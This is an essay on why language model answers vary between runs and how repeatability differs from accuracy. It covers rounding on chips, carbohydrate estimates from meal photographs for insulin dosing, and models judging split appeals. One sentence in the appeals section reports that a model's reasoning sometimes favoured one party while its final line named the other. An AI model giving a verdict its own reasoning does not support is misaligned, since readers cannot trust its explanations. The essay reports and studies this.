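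A chip that kept only three digits could get different totals for 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 depending on the order in which it added them. Working from left to right, it would lose each 0.4 to rounding and end up with 100. If two parts of the chip each added one pair, they would get 100 and 0.8, which together round to 101. The exact total is 101.2. Real chips keep more digits, but a token's score depends on an enormous number of such sums, and the order of addition can determine which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher.

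Thinking Machines Lab points out that the same large multiplication gives exactly the same result a thousand times in a row on a chip whose many parts work at the same time. Engineers had often blamed such chips for the varying answers, because the parts may finish in an unpredictable order. If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return exactly the same texts. But users don't control how many other people are using the service at the same moment, so the model looks random to them.

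### Eighty biographies of Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent Alibaba's large open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature 0. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Stability, the share of runs that return the most common answer, was 7.8 percent.

All thousand texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ran through Feynman's date of birth, May 11, 1918. His birthplace came next, given as "Queens, New York" in 992 texts and "New York City" in eight. Queens is part of New York City, so both are true and the difference didn't matter. The model was 99.2 percent stable at this point, although it looks erratic when whole texts are compared. When the researchers replaced the operations that depended on batch size with versions that always add numbers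 in the same order, all thousand texts were identical.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a busy server, and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. Usually the two answers matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched completely. But in most of the pairs that differed, almost no tokens matched after the first difference. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is worse in models that write out long reasoning before they answer, since an early difference can lead to a different line of argument.

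Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities varied between runs. They ran questions through four open models fifty times each, in batches with other questions, on four kinds of chip. About 90 percent of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points. The large variations occurred where a token's probability was between roughly 0.2 and 0.8, so another token was also fairly likely.

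Rounding changes the scores by about the same amount across the range of probabilities, but softmax turns this into a larger change in probability near the middle. With two tokens, increasing the gap between their scores by 0.1 raises a probability of 50 percent to 52.5 percent, but one of 99 percent only to 99.1. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern for every model and chip, and for versions of one model from 270 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They suggest that one run may therefore be enough to estimate how fragile an answer is, because the token probabilities show where the choice between tokens was close.

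They also argue that rounding matters at higher temperatures. It does change the probabilities, but the effect seems small compared with the randomness of sampling. A token with a 52.5 percent chance comes up nearly as often as one with a 50 percent chance. At temperature 0, the same small shift can determine whether a token always appears or never does.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature 0, at three levels of server load. When the wording of an answer changed, the final number usually stayed the same. For Qwen3-30B, load changed the text of 790 answers but the final result of only 33, or 2.5 percent of the problems. For Llama-3.1-70B, it changed 484 texts and 16 results. That is some reassurance for maths problems, but in a verdict or an estimate of the carbohydrates in a meal, the token that changes may be the answer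 itself.

### What repeatability costs and who offers it

Always adding in the same order means giving up some of the methods that make the chips fast. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, a thousand short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the repeatable version. Gond and colleagues found a larger slowdown on a shared server. Eleven ordinary requests produced a combined 931 tokens a second, but only 415 when one of the eleven required a repeatable answer. They thought this might be why people used repeatable inference mostly for debugging and verification.

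Making output repeatable now slows models down less than it did. Gond and colleagues' own system generates tokens in the usual fast way, recomputes them in groups of fixed size, and goes back wherever the two results differ. *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. Xin and colleagues' system keeps most of the fast methods but prevents batch size from affecting which one the software picks. It takes 4 to 17 percent longer than usual per token, while the existing repeatable modes take between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as usual.

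People who run an open model on their own machines can therefore get repeatable answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that produces them in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. A competing program, vLLM, has a similar mode, which its *Batch Invariance* page still labels as beta.

Customers of the large commercial services get much less. According to OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, the company makes only a "best effort" to return the same answer for the same seed. Users in a forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, report that OpenAI is retiring the setting in one of its interfaces and does not offer it in another. Microsoft warns that answers can vary even when the seed and the server configuration both match. Cohere tells customers that the same seed gives the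 same tokens, though updates to the model may end this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 no longer have a temperature setting, and they ignore any value a user sends, according to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models.

Even the best repeatable mode works only within one setup. Xin and colleagues say their outputs match only when the model, hardware arrangement and settings are the same. But two pocket calculators from different makers will give the same answer to 34957 + 70764.

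### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

With that qualification, engineers can make a language model as repeatable as a calculator, but this does not make its answers more accurate. In SGLang's repeatable mode, Qwen3-30B wrote the same text at every level of load and got the same 84 of Xin and colleagues' 1,319 problems wrong each time. Its accuracy was 93.6 percent, compared with 93.7 to 94.0 percent for the ordinary version, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty.

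Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* how much a model's consistency can differ from its accuracy. They asked each model the same multiple-choice questions ten times, at temperatures from 0.3 to 1, and counted an answer as consistent if the model picked the same option at least nine times. One test covered general knowledge, with four options per question, and the other used questions from the US medical licensing exam, with five. The table gives a selection of the results.

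| Model | Test | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | general | 0.3 | 53% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | general | 1.0 | 11% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | general | 0.3 | 96% | 84% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | general | 0.3 | 99% | 71% |
| BioMistral-7B | medical | 0.3 | 75% | 34% |

At the lowest temperature, small models mostly answered between 50 and 80 percent of the questions consistently, and the three larger ones at least 96 percent. These models are old, but a model of any age can be consistent and wrong. Mixtral hardly ever varied its answers, and it was consistently wrong on more than a quarter of the questions. BioMistral, a model trained on medical texts, answered three quarters of the medical questions consistently, and about two thirds of those answers were wrong.

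Agreement between runs can still be informative. When Llama-3-8B at temperature 1 gave the same answer nine times out of ten, it was right 94 percent of the time, although its overall accuracy was only 43 percent. But a user would have to know already that agreement indicates accuracy in their model, as it does in Llama but not in BioMistral. Repeatability also doesn't make a model more human-like. If anything, it makes the model's answers less like the spread of human ones, since a person who answers the same hard question on ten different days will usually vary.

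Repeatability also applies only to identical input. OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* warns developers that a single extra space or line break can change the output. Pinhanez and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which changing only the numbers in a maths question made models do worse. A calculator gives 95 for both 36 + 59 and 59 + 36, and its user can see that these are the same question. Two people who ask a chatbot about the same symptom will almost never type the same words, so a model that is perfectly repeatable in the engineers' sense could still give them different advice.

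### Does thinking require consistency?

In *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, a commentary in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the psychologist Nicole Cruz (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from inconsistency. She considers logical consistency the basis of all thinking. People cannot see both the duck and the rabbit in the ambiguous drawing at once, and she argues that they likewise cannot give a single meaning to two contradictory statements, but can only switch between them. When they notice a contradiction, they stop and reconsider.

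She says that language models routinely contradict themselves or change the subject in the middle of an argument, and seem unable to notice. She regards this as a natural consequence of stochastic mechanisms with no connection to any ground truth. If she is right, language models cannot think, and more data or computing power will not change this. She contrasts them with calculators, which follow precise rules that anyone can look up.

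One of her examples is Lord's paradox, for which a model might offer a different solution every time someone asks. This statistical puzzle from 1967 is about comparing how two groups change over time. Competent people also give different answers to it. In the original version, two statisticians analyse the same data by respectable methods and reach opposite conclusions.

Variation between runs also isn't a contradiction in the sense Cruz's argument needs. If a model defends one solution on Monday and another on Tuesday, neither answer contains a contradiction, and no single process involved both. People do the same when they grade an essay differently in March and June, but they may remember the first grade and can try to explain the change, while a model normally starts each run without any record of the others.

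Thinking Machines Lab's experiment makes it hard to argue that randomness is what stops Qwen from thinking. If it were, fixing the order of addition at temperature 0 would have made Qwen able to think, and surely nobody believes that it did. Cruz could reply that a deterministic model still contradicts itself. That is true, but the argument would then depend on the contradictions rather than on randomness.

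Contradiction within one answer fits Cruz's argument much better than variation between answers. One run in Jackson's phone book example seems to contain such a contradiction, since the model found an exception to its own list of conditions. A model that always gave the same answer would repeat the contradiction every time. People contradict themselves too, particularly in long documents, and Cruz accepts that they often miss inconsistencies when a problem is complex. She claims only that thinking depends on consistency "however local and fragile". So the disagreement is about whether models ever detect and correct a contradiction, and how often they do so compared with people.

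Her claim that they can't seems too strong. Sampling produces a contradiction only if the model gives a contradictory continuation a substantial probability, which the softmax formula doesn't require. Models now write long mathematical proofs that a program checks step by step, which would hardly be possible if their output always drifted into inconsistency.

The third possibility is a contradiction between answers to related questions. People are prone to this. In a 1983 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and 85 percent judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People also show belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument when they already believe its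 conclusion and reject an argument of the same form when they don't. The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026) reports that language models show this bias too. Jake Russin, a Brown researcher who was not involved in the study, cautioned in the article that models learn to predict human language, so they may only be imitating the pattern.

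Some inconsistency between beliefs may be reasonable. Philosophers discuss the case of an author who believes every sentence in her book but, knowing that most books contain mistakes, also believes that hers contains at least one. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet it would be odd to say that she isn't thinking. Cruz's requirement allows for this case only because it is local, so it gives her no grounds for ruling out a system whose answers to separate questions conflict.

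Whether language models think matters less for delegation than Cruz's argument might suggest, since calculators don't think and people rightly trust them with sums. Contradictions matter because they can expose errors that repetition misses. Asking Mixtral the same question ten times would not have exposed the answers it consistently got wrong, but asking a related question might have. If a model's answer about which of two drugs is safer changes when the user reverses the order of their names, the user can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing anything about either drug.

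## Carbohydrates estimated from a photograph of a meal

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they inject it or wear a pump. Before a meal, they estimate how many grams of carbohydrate it contains and divide by the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers for them. If one unit covers 10 g, a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate needs 6 units. Many pumps and apps do the division and adjust the result for the person's current blood sugar. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar too high, and too much can cause hypoglycaemia, blood sugar so low that the person may pass out.

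A calculator can do the division. The number of grams also has a correct answer, which anyone could find with a kitchen scale and a food table, but at a restaurant people mostly judge by eye. Yao Qin, an AI researcher with type 1 diabetes, told a conference in June 2026 that the proper procedure is to look up every item on the plate and add up the carbohydrates. She said she really makes "a random guess", according to AJMC's *AI Reshaping Diabetes Care From Nutrition to Clinical Decisions* (2026).

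A language model that accepts images can estimate the grams of carbohydrate instead. In July 2025, Diabettech's *In Conversation with…. Carb Counting with AI* described a trial of several chatbots on photographs of food. The chatbots that suggested an insulin dose divided their estimates correctly by the ratio in the question, 18 g per unit. But the estimates differed widely, and a wrong estimate gives a wrong dose even when the division is correct.

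The estimate doesn't have to be exact. *Nutrition education to type 1 diabetes patients* cites one study in which errors of 10 g made no significant difference to blood sugar after meals, and another in which errors of 20 g made it worse. The average meals in *Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management* contained 58 g at breakfast, 78 g at lunch and 81 g at dinner. An error of 10 g is about a sixth of that breakfast or an eighth of that dinner.

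### The paella and the cheese sandwich

Tim Street, who runs the website Diabettech, tested how much a model's estimates vary when the photograph stays the same. In April 2026, Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times* reported that he had sent each of 13 phone photographs of real meals to each of four models about 500 times, making 26,904 queries in all. He adapted the prompt from iAPS, an open-source program that automates insulin delivery, and used the lowest randomness setting available. This was a temperature of 0.01, according to the preprint's methods section as quoted on Hacker News by a commenter called YeGoblynQueenne. Even at this setting, rounding on a busy server can change an answer.

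In the table, variation is the standard deviation of a model's answers to one photograph (roughly, their typical distance from their average) as a percentage of that average. The dose columns give the difference between the lowest and highest answers to one photograph, converted to insulin at one unit per 10 g of carbohydrate.

| Model | Median variation | Median gap in dose | Largest gap in dose |
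|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.9 units | 13.6 units |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 2.3 units | 16.6 units |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 2.9 units | 16.2 units |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 4.7 units | 42.9 units |

The largest gap came from a photograph of paella, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ran from 55 g to 484 g. Street calls the difference of 42.9 units of insulin "a potential fatality", and 484 g is about as much carbohydrate as six average dinners contain. But these were the two most extreme of more than 500 answers, so the gap shows little about how often a user would get either one. The paella also came from a restaurant, and Street had no reference value for it.

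The median variation is a better guide to ordinary use. For a dinner with 80 g of carbohydrate, a variation of 11 percent is a standard deviation of about 9 g. If the answers followed a bell curve, about one in four would be more than 10 g away from the model's average. At Claude's 2.4 percent, practically none would be. A user who asks only once cannot tell how much the model's answers vary.

Claude's estimates could be consistent but inaccurate. One photograph showed a cheese sandwich with two thick slices of white bread. The packet listed 20 g of carbohydrate per slice, and cheddar contains almost none, so the reference value was 40 g. Claude and both Gemini models estimated about 28 g. Claude's 510 answers had a variation of only 0.3 percent, and every one was about 12 g too low, or 1.2 units of insulin at Street's ratio. GPT-5.4's estimates were too high, averaging 74 g.

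Twenty-eight grams is 14 g per slice, which would suit thinner bread, so the three models' estimates may have been based on a standard slice. Agreement between runs, and between three models from two companies, did not indicate accuracy here. The models also named some foods consistently but wrongly. Claude called a Bakewell tart a "Linzer torte" in all 510 queries.

For five photographs, Street could check the estimates against packet labels or weighed portions. All of Claude's answers for these meals would have led to an insulin dose within 2 units of the correct one. GPT-5.4 missed by more than 2 units in 37 percent of queries and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 12 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed by more than 5 units in 12 percent, and its worst answer would have meant 11.3 units too many for a meal containing 34 g of carbohydrate. Five photographs are too few to rank the models, since replacing one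 meal could change the order.

The prompt also asked for a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each food. The models' average scores were between 0.78 and 0.91. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was never stronger than 0.17 in either direction, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Claude's estimates were off by 17.3 g on average when its confidence was above 0.85, and by 9.1 g when it was lower. These figures come from thousands of answers but only nine foods with reference values, so they don't prove that high confidence goes with larger errors in general, but they are a good reason for users to ignore the score.

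Street has type 1 diabetes, according to AI Productivity's *AI Carb Counting Fails Consistency Test Across 27,000 Queries*, and is a patient advocate rather than an academic researcher. In April he said he was submitting the paper to the journal *Diabetologia*. Diabettech's *Almost AGI?*, a follow-up on his website, still called it a preprint in late November 2026, and no journal version seems to have appeared. Anyone can check his findings on variation by sending the same photograph 500 times, so they depend little on his judgement. His findings on accuracy depend on it more, because he set the reference values, and four of the nine were his own estimates of portions.

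### The same meal from another angle

Street reused the same photographs, but people rarely photograph a meal twice from exactly the same position. In *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, Wang, Lane and Waki (2026) separated a model's run-to-run variation from its sensitivity to how a meal looks in the picture. They collected 20 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one meal. The camera angle changed in ten pairs, and the arrangement of the dishes changed in the other ten. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 estimated the nutrients in every photograph 60 times, on settings meant to remove randomness.

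Call the two photographs A and B. Each answer about photograph A is the model's average answer for it, *μ<sub>A</sub>*, plus a chance deviation *ε<sub>A</sub>* that averages zero, and likewise for B. The difference between one answer about A and one about B is then

*D* = (*μ<sub>A</sub>* − *μ<sub>B</sub>*) + (*ε<sub>A</sub>* − *ε<sub>B</sub>*)

Squaring *D* gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. The product averages zero because the chance deviations do. Separate requests are also independent of each other, so the average square of the second bracket is just the two variances added together. This leaves

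E[*D*²] = (*μ<sub>A</sub>* − *μ<sub>B</sub>*)² + Var(*Y<sub>A</sub>*) + Var(*Y<sub>B</sub>*)

where *Y<sub>A</sub>* and *Y<sub>B</sub>* are the answers and E means the average over many repetitions.

Suppose a model's answers average 60 g for one photograph of a plate of pasta and 66 g for another, with a standard deviation of 4 g each time (the numbers are invented). If we take one answer about each photograph, the expected squared difference is 6² + 4² + 4² = 68, so the two answers would typically differ by √68, or about 8.2 g. Two answers about the *same* photograph would typically differ by √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 g. If engineers made the model perfectly repeatable, the two photographs would still get answers 6 g apart.

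GPT-5.1, the newer model, varied more overall than GPT-4o. Run-to-run variation was about the same for both, and the difference arose mainly because GPT-5.1's estimates changed more when the photograph changed. GPT-4o's estimates changed more when the dishes were rearranged than when the camera angle changed, while GPT-5.1's changed about equally in both cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that the newer model is more sensitive to small visual details. That may well help it recognise a sauce, but moving the rice across the tray doesn't change the amount. For both models, estimates of energy were the steadiest, followed by carbohydrate and protein, and then salt and fibre, which are barely visible in a photograph.

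Twenty meals and two models cannot show that newer models are generally more sensitive. Wang and colleagues also had no true values, so they could not say whether either model was accurate, or whether a change of angle made an estimate better or worse. (Two of the three own shares in a start-up that plans to sell such technology.)

### Errors against weighed food

*Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (Li, 2026) used true values for many more meals. Li, who works for the company Link Heart, used public data from a feeding trial in Perth, Western Australia, where staff weighed all food and drink before and after each meal. Li gave eight current models photographs of 802 meals, taken before and after eating. The study was mainly about energy, but the models also estimated carbohydrate.

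Seven of the eight models overestimated a whole day's carbohydrate by 11 to 25 percent on average, and Claude Haiku 5.5 overestimated it by 1 percent. The errors varied widely from day to day. Gemini 4 Argon was 11 percent too high on average, but about 95 percent of its daily estimates should fall between 29 percent too low and 51 percent too high. An error of 51 percent on a 78 g lunch would be 40 g, or 4 units of insulin at 10 g per unit.

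A good average can also come from two errors that cancel. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 saw only the photograph taken before the meal, its estimates of the energy people ate were on average only 1 kcal per meal too low. But it had underestimated the food on the tray by an average of 104 kcal, and people left an average of 103 kcal uneaten, which it could not have seen. Anyone who tested the model only on average intake would conclude that it estimated meals well. For people who finish their food, its estimates would be about 100 kcal too low.

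The models' energy estimates were also too close to that of a typical meal, so they were too high on days when people ate little and too low on days when they ate a lot. People with type 1 diabetes make a similar mistake with carbohydrate. *Nutrition education to type 1 diabetes patients* cites a study in which they overestimated most small meals and underestimated most large ones, and suggests that they start from a standard dose and adjust it by a unit or two. The models may therefore err in the same direction as people, but that doesn't help someone who is eating an unusually large dinner. More computation didn't help much. When Li had the models reason more on 100 of the meals, Haiku's error fell by 4.2 percentage points, but the other seven models' errors changed by less than one point.

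### What averaging repairs

Street advises people to ask three to five times and look at the spread. People could also average the answers. If the answers are independent and each has a standard deviation of 4 g, the average of *n* answers has a standard deviation of 4/√*n* g, which is 2 g for four answers and 1 g for sixteen. Averaging doesn't reduce bias or, if every answer is based on the same photograph, any error that photograph causes.

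The pasta example shows how much each remedy helps. Suppose the plate contains 55 g of carbohydrate, and the person is equally likely to take either photograph. The model's average answer over both is 63 g, a bias of 8 g. The average for each photograph is 3 g away from that overall average, and repeated answers to the same photograph have a standard deviation of 4 g. The squares of these three errors add up as follows.

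| Method | Bias | Photograph | Chance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph, one query | 64 | 9 | 16 | 9.4 g |
| One photograph, average of 16 queries | 64 | 9 | 1 | 8.6 g |
| Both photographs, one query each | 64 | 0 | 8 | 8.5 g |
| Both photographs, 16 queries each | 64 | 0 | 0.5 | 8.0 g |

A second photograph reduces the error here as much as fifteen more queries about the first. Thirty-two queries still leave an error of 8 g. Errors from real camera angles would not cancel as neatly as these two do. Wang and colleagues recommend using more photographs and more queries, but point out that both take more of the user's time and money.

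Li's results suggest that run-to-run variation is a small part of the error for current models too. A model's estimates of the same meal's energy differed between two calls by an average of 6 to 12 percent of the true value. The models' overall errors were between about 19 and 29 percent, and repeating the whole test three times on 100 meals changed them by at most 1.4 percentage points. If a model's total error is 20 percent and its run-to-run variation is 5 percent, removing all the variation leaves an error of 19.4 percent, the square root of 400 − 25.

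Repeated queries can still protect against rare, wild answers, especially if the user takes the median rather than the average. If one answer in fifty is absurd, five queries will include at least one absurd answer about 10 percent of the time, and it will distort the average. The median, the middle answer of the five, goes badly wrong only if at least three are absurd. Taking the median would be useful with the paella. With the cheese sandwich, Claude's average, median and nearly all its individual answers were 28 g, and this consistency would have reassured the user for no good reason.

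Averaging different models can reduce bias when their errors point in opposite directions, as with the two teachers whose marks averaged close to the correct one. The four models' typical answers for the sandwich were 28, 28, 28 and 74 g. Their average of 39.5 g is almost exactly right, but only by luck. A user who followed the majority would have chosen 28 g, and a user without the packet had no reason to expect the outlier to raise the average by the right amount.

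Unlike random error, a steady bias can be corrected once someone has measured it. Li tried this by adjusting each model's energy estimates with two constants, calculated from 20 meals that other people had eaten. Claude Opus 5.5's average error over a day fell from 12.1 percent to 0.5 percent. But its errors on single days still spanned about 67 percentage points, down from about 74, and for two of the other models the range widened. A general correction removes only the bias that all meals share. Street's models overestimated carbohydrate on average, so scaling all their answers down would have moved the three low estimates of the sandwich further from 40 g.

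### How accurate people are

One reader of Street's blog objected that no one could conclude the models were unsafe without asking people to judge the same photographs, because people might be worse. Street replied that studies had already shown people to be inaccurate, and that people were generally better at "providing much less of a spread on a carb count".

People are also inaccurate at this task. Vasiloglou, Mougiakakou and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study on Carbohydrate Estimation*, showed photographs of 54 weighed hospital meals to six dietitians, each with at least five years' experience of carbohydrate counting for people with diabetes. The dietitians' average error was 14.9 g, and only 35 percent of their estimates were within 10 g. GoCARB, an app built to estimate carbohydrates by measuring food volume from two photographs, had an average error of 14.8 g. By comparison,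 the three models' 12 g error on the sandwich is not unusual, though a dietitian with the bread packet in front of her would not have made it.

Patients did worse in *Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations of Individuals*, where 19 people with type 1 diabetes made 114 estimates with an average error of 27.9 g. Of those estimates, 41 percent were off by 20 g or more. Vasiloglou and colleagues cite a study in which 50 adults did better, with an average error of 20 percent of the meal's carbohydrate, which would be about 16 g for an average dinner.

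Whether people's answers vary less than a model's depends on whether one compares answers from the same person or from different people. Street measured how much one model's answers to one photograph vary, so the fair comparison is with how much one person's answers to one photograph vary. Nobody seems to have measured this for people with diabetes. The review *Assessing Carbohydrate Counting Accuracy* did not find even a standardised measure of how precisely patients estimate carbohydrate.

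The nearest evidence is *Assessment of Dietary Intake Using Food Photography and Video Recording* (Naaman, Parrett and colleagues, 2021), a Glasgow study that tested how well a dietitian's analysis of food photographs matched weighed food records. To check reliability, the researchers repeated the analysis for 20 days of photographs, up to three years later. The two sets of carbohydrate estimates had a correlation of 0.77. For energy, 95 percent of the differences between the two analyses should fall between −438 and +530 kcal a day. Participants ate about 1,600 kcal a day on average.

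That range is 968 kcal wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 247 kcal for the difference between two readings. As in Wang and colleagues' formula, two independent readings each contribute a variance, so a single reading has a standard deviation of 247/√2, or about 175 kcal, roughly 11 percent of an average day's energy. Li found that models' energy estimates for single meals had a median run-to-run variation of 3.5 to 8.2 percent, and adding up three meals would normally reduce it. By this rough comparison, a trained person varied more than current models do. However, the Glasgow dietitian had to identify foods from participants' own snapshots and look up portion sizes, and twenty days of one person's work is limited evidence.

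Differences between people are also large. In the study of 19 patients, some errors reached 200 g. Dietitians agree better. The six in Vasiloglou and colleagues' study scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. But agreement was lower in *An Evaluation of ChatGPT for Nutrient Content Estimation from Meal Photographs*, where ChatGPT and seven dietitians judged 38 photographs. Their scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.67 depending on the nutrient, and were lowest for carbohydrate. Leaving ChatGPT out did not significantly change the scores, so the dietitians disagreed with one another about as much as with ChatGPT.

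Street's claim is therefore unproven and, as a general statement, probably wrong. It is more plausible for extreme answers, because a person who estimated one day that the paella contained 55 g of carbohydrate would be unlikely to say 484 g the next.

Street's *DTN-UK statement on Large Language Models* appeared in January 2026, three months before the preprint. He wrote it for the UK's diabetes technology network, on whose committee he sits. It accepts general chatbots for a first estimate from a photograph, but warns that they cannot safely recommend insulin doses and that people should always check their output against reliable data. Since Street also wrote the preprint, this warning is not an independent judgement. The statement also advises people to give the model more specific data, such as the weight of the food, because this makes the answers much more accurate. Weighing the food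 replaces the hardest part of the estimate, and the model then does little more than look up the food's carbohydrate content and multiply it by the weight.

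## Appeals decided by judges and by language models

The US federal Courts of Appeals, one level below the Supreme Court, usually hear cases in panels of three judges. When a panel splits two to one, three experienced lawyers have read the same briefs and record, and one of them thinks the other two are wrong. The majority's answer decides the case because it has two votes, and no one can check it the way they could check a sum.

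### Five hundred split decisions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, turned 500 such decisions into a test. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They told o1 to argue both sides equally strongly, not to hint at who had won, and to change the names, because models had almost certainly read the original opinions. They then asked three leading models of late 2024 to think step by step and say which party should win. Each model got each question 20 times, with identical wording, at temperature 0.

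If 14 of a model's 20 runs favour one party and six favour the other, its stability on that question is 70 percent. Stability cannot fall below 50 percent because there are only two parties. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a model unstable on a question if any of the 20 runs differs from the rest.

| Model | Unstable questions | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
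| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The middle column makes the models look more erratic than they were. If a model gives its usual answer with probability *p*, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 42 percent at 70 percent stability and 9.5 percent at 95 percent stability, and it never exceeds 50 percent. Two runs of Gemini would therefore have disagreed on at most about a quarter of the 500 questions, two runs of GPT-4o on about a fifth, and two runs of Claude on about one in twenty. The real figures are probably lower, since many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions had stability just under 100 percent. The count of unstable questions also depends on the number of runs. A model with 95 percent stability has a 64 percent chance of giving at least one unusual answer in twenty runs, but only a 23 percent chance in five.

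Still, a litigant would be unhappy with a one-in-twenty chance that the same judge would have ruled the other way on the same papers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models with James Shull, a Virginia judge who decided a custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they did produce reasons. A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers that one model had given to the same question, and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments or interests. One question concerned a restriction on commercial speech, which is lawful only if it is no more extensive than necessary. In some runs the models found that the restriction met this test, and in others that it didn't. Judges disagree about such tests in the same way. But the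 expert's finding also means that a reader of one well-argued answer can't tell whether another run would produce an equally good argument for the other side.

There is only weak evidence that a model's answers are less stable when a case is close. All three models were unstable on only 24 questions, compared with the 11.5 expected if their instability were unrelated. Most of the instability was specific to one model. Claude gave the same answer all 20 times on 89 percent of the questions, although every question had divided a panel of judges.

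The models agreed with the courts about as often as guessing would. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report a margin of error of about one percentage point, which would put GPT-4o and Claude slightly above chance and Gemini below it. But that margin is right only if the 10,000 answers from each model are independent. They are not, because each model answered 500 questions 20 times each, and most of the 20 answers are identical. With 500 questions the margin is closer to four points, so it is hard to distinguish any of the three models from chance. A third of the judges on these panels disagreed with the result, so it is also unclear how much agreement a good model should show.

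The models agreed with one another more often, on 70 to 79 percent of answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that o1's summaries may lean towards one side, or that similar training makes the models answer alike. If the summaries do lean, the models and the judges weren't quite deciding the same cases, since the judges had full briefs and the models had about 665 words.

### Taking a majority of several runs

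An obvious remedy is to run the model several times and take the majority. With three runs at 70 percent stability, the usual answer wins if all three runs return it or if exactly two do:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

| Runs in each vote | Vote gives the usual answer | Two separate votes disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 42% |
| 3 | 78% | 34% |
| 5 | 84% | 27% |
| 9 | 90% | 18% |

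Voting makes the result steadier, but more correct only where the usual answer is correct. It doesn't remove a consistent error, as with the cheese sandwich. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 70 percent of the time on every question in some set, and that answer is right on 55 percent of the questions. A single run is then right 52 percent of the time, a vote of three 52.8 percent, and a vote of unlimited runs 55 percent. On the questions where the usual answer is wrong, a vote of three raises the chance of an error from 70 to 78 percent.

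An appeals court also decides by a majority of three, but its judges have different careers and convictions and can try to persuade each other before they vote. Three runs of one model share any leanings the model has. Courts also publish the dissent, so everyone can see that the case was close. A service that ran a model nine times and reported only the winner would hide a five-to-four split that it could easily have reported.

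### Tests of newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the models of 2025 and 2026 with identical prompts. The closest study, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), examines a different kind of instability. It uses five of the 500 American questions, five split decisions from England and Wales, and five from Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty models, counting versions with more or less reasoning separately, then acted as judges. In every trial, the judge read the facts and one argument for each party, written by two different models.

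Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen party, so a judge unaffected by the quality of advocacy would side with every advocate half the time. None of the twenty judges did. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and about 70 percent of cases, depending on the judge. When the gap between advocates was widest, the stronger one won 67 percent of cases before Gemini 3 Pro with a large reasoning budget, 73 percent before Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same budget, and at least 87 percent before two DeepSeek models.

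It is hard to say what the right figure is because, as Suttle and Lillis point out, a judge should sometimes change his mind on hearing a good argument but should not always side with the better speaker. A low figure could also come from a model that cannot tell strong arguments from weak ones and picks at random. Human judges presumably favour good advocates too, since clients pay so much for them, but no human judges heard these arguments. More worryingly, a model's reasoning occasionally appeared to favour one party while its last line named the other.

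*Time as Structure* (2026) describes a test for contradictions between related answers. GPT-5.4 answered six questions about whether someone had brought a legal claim in time, such as the deadline, the date of the claim and how many days late it was. These answers have to agree arithmetically. When the model answered the questions separately, it contradicted itself in four of seven cases. When it answered all six in one request, the contradictions disappeared, but its verdicts matched the tribunal's in four cases instead of five. Seven cases is a very small sample, but the result is another example of consistency improving while accuracy doesn't.

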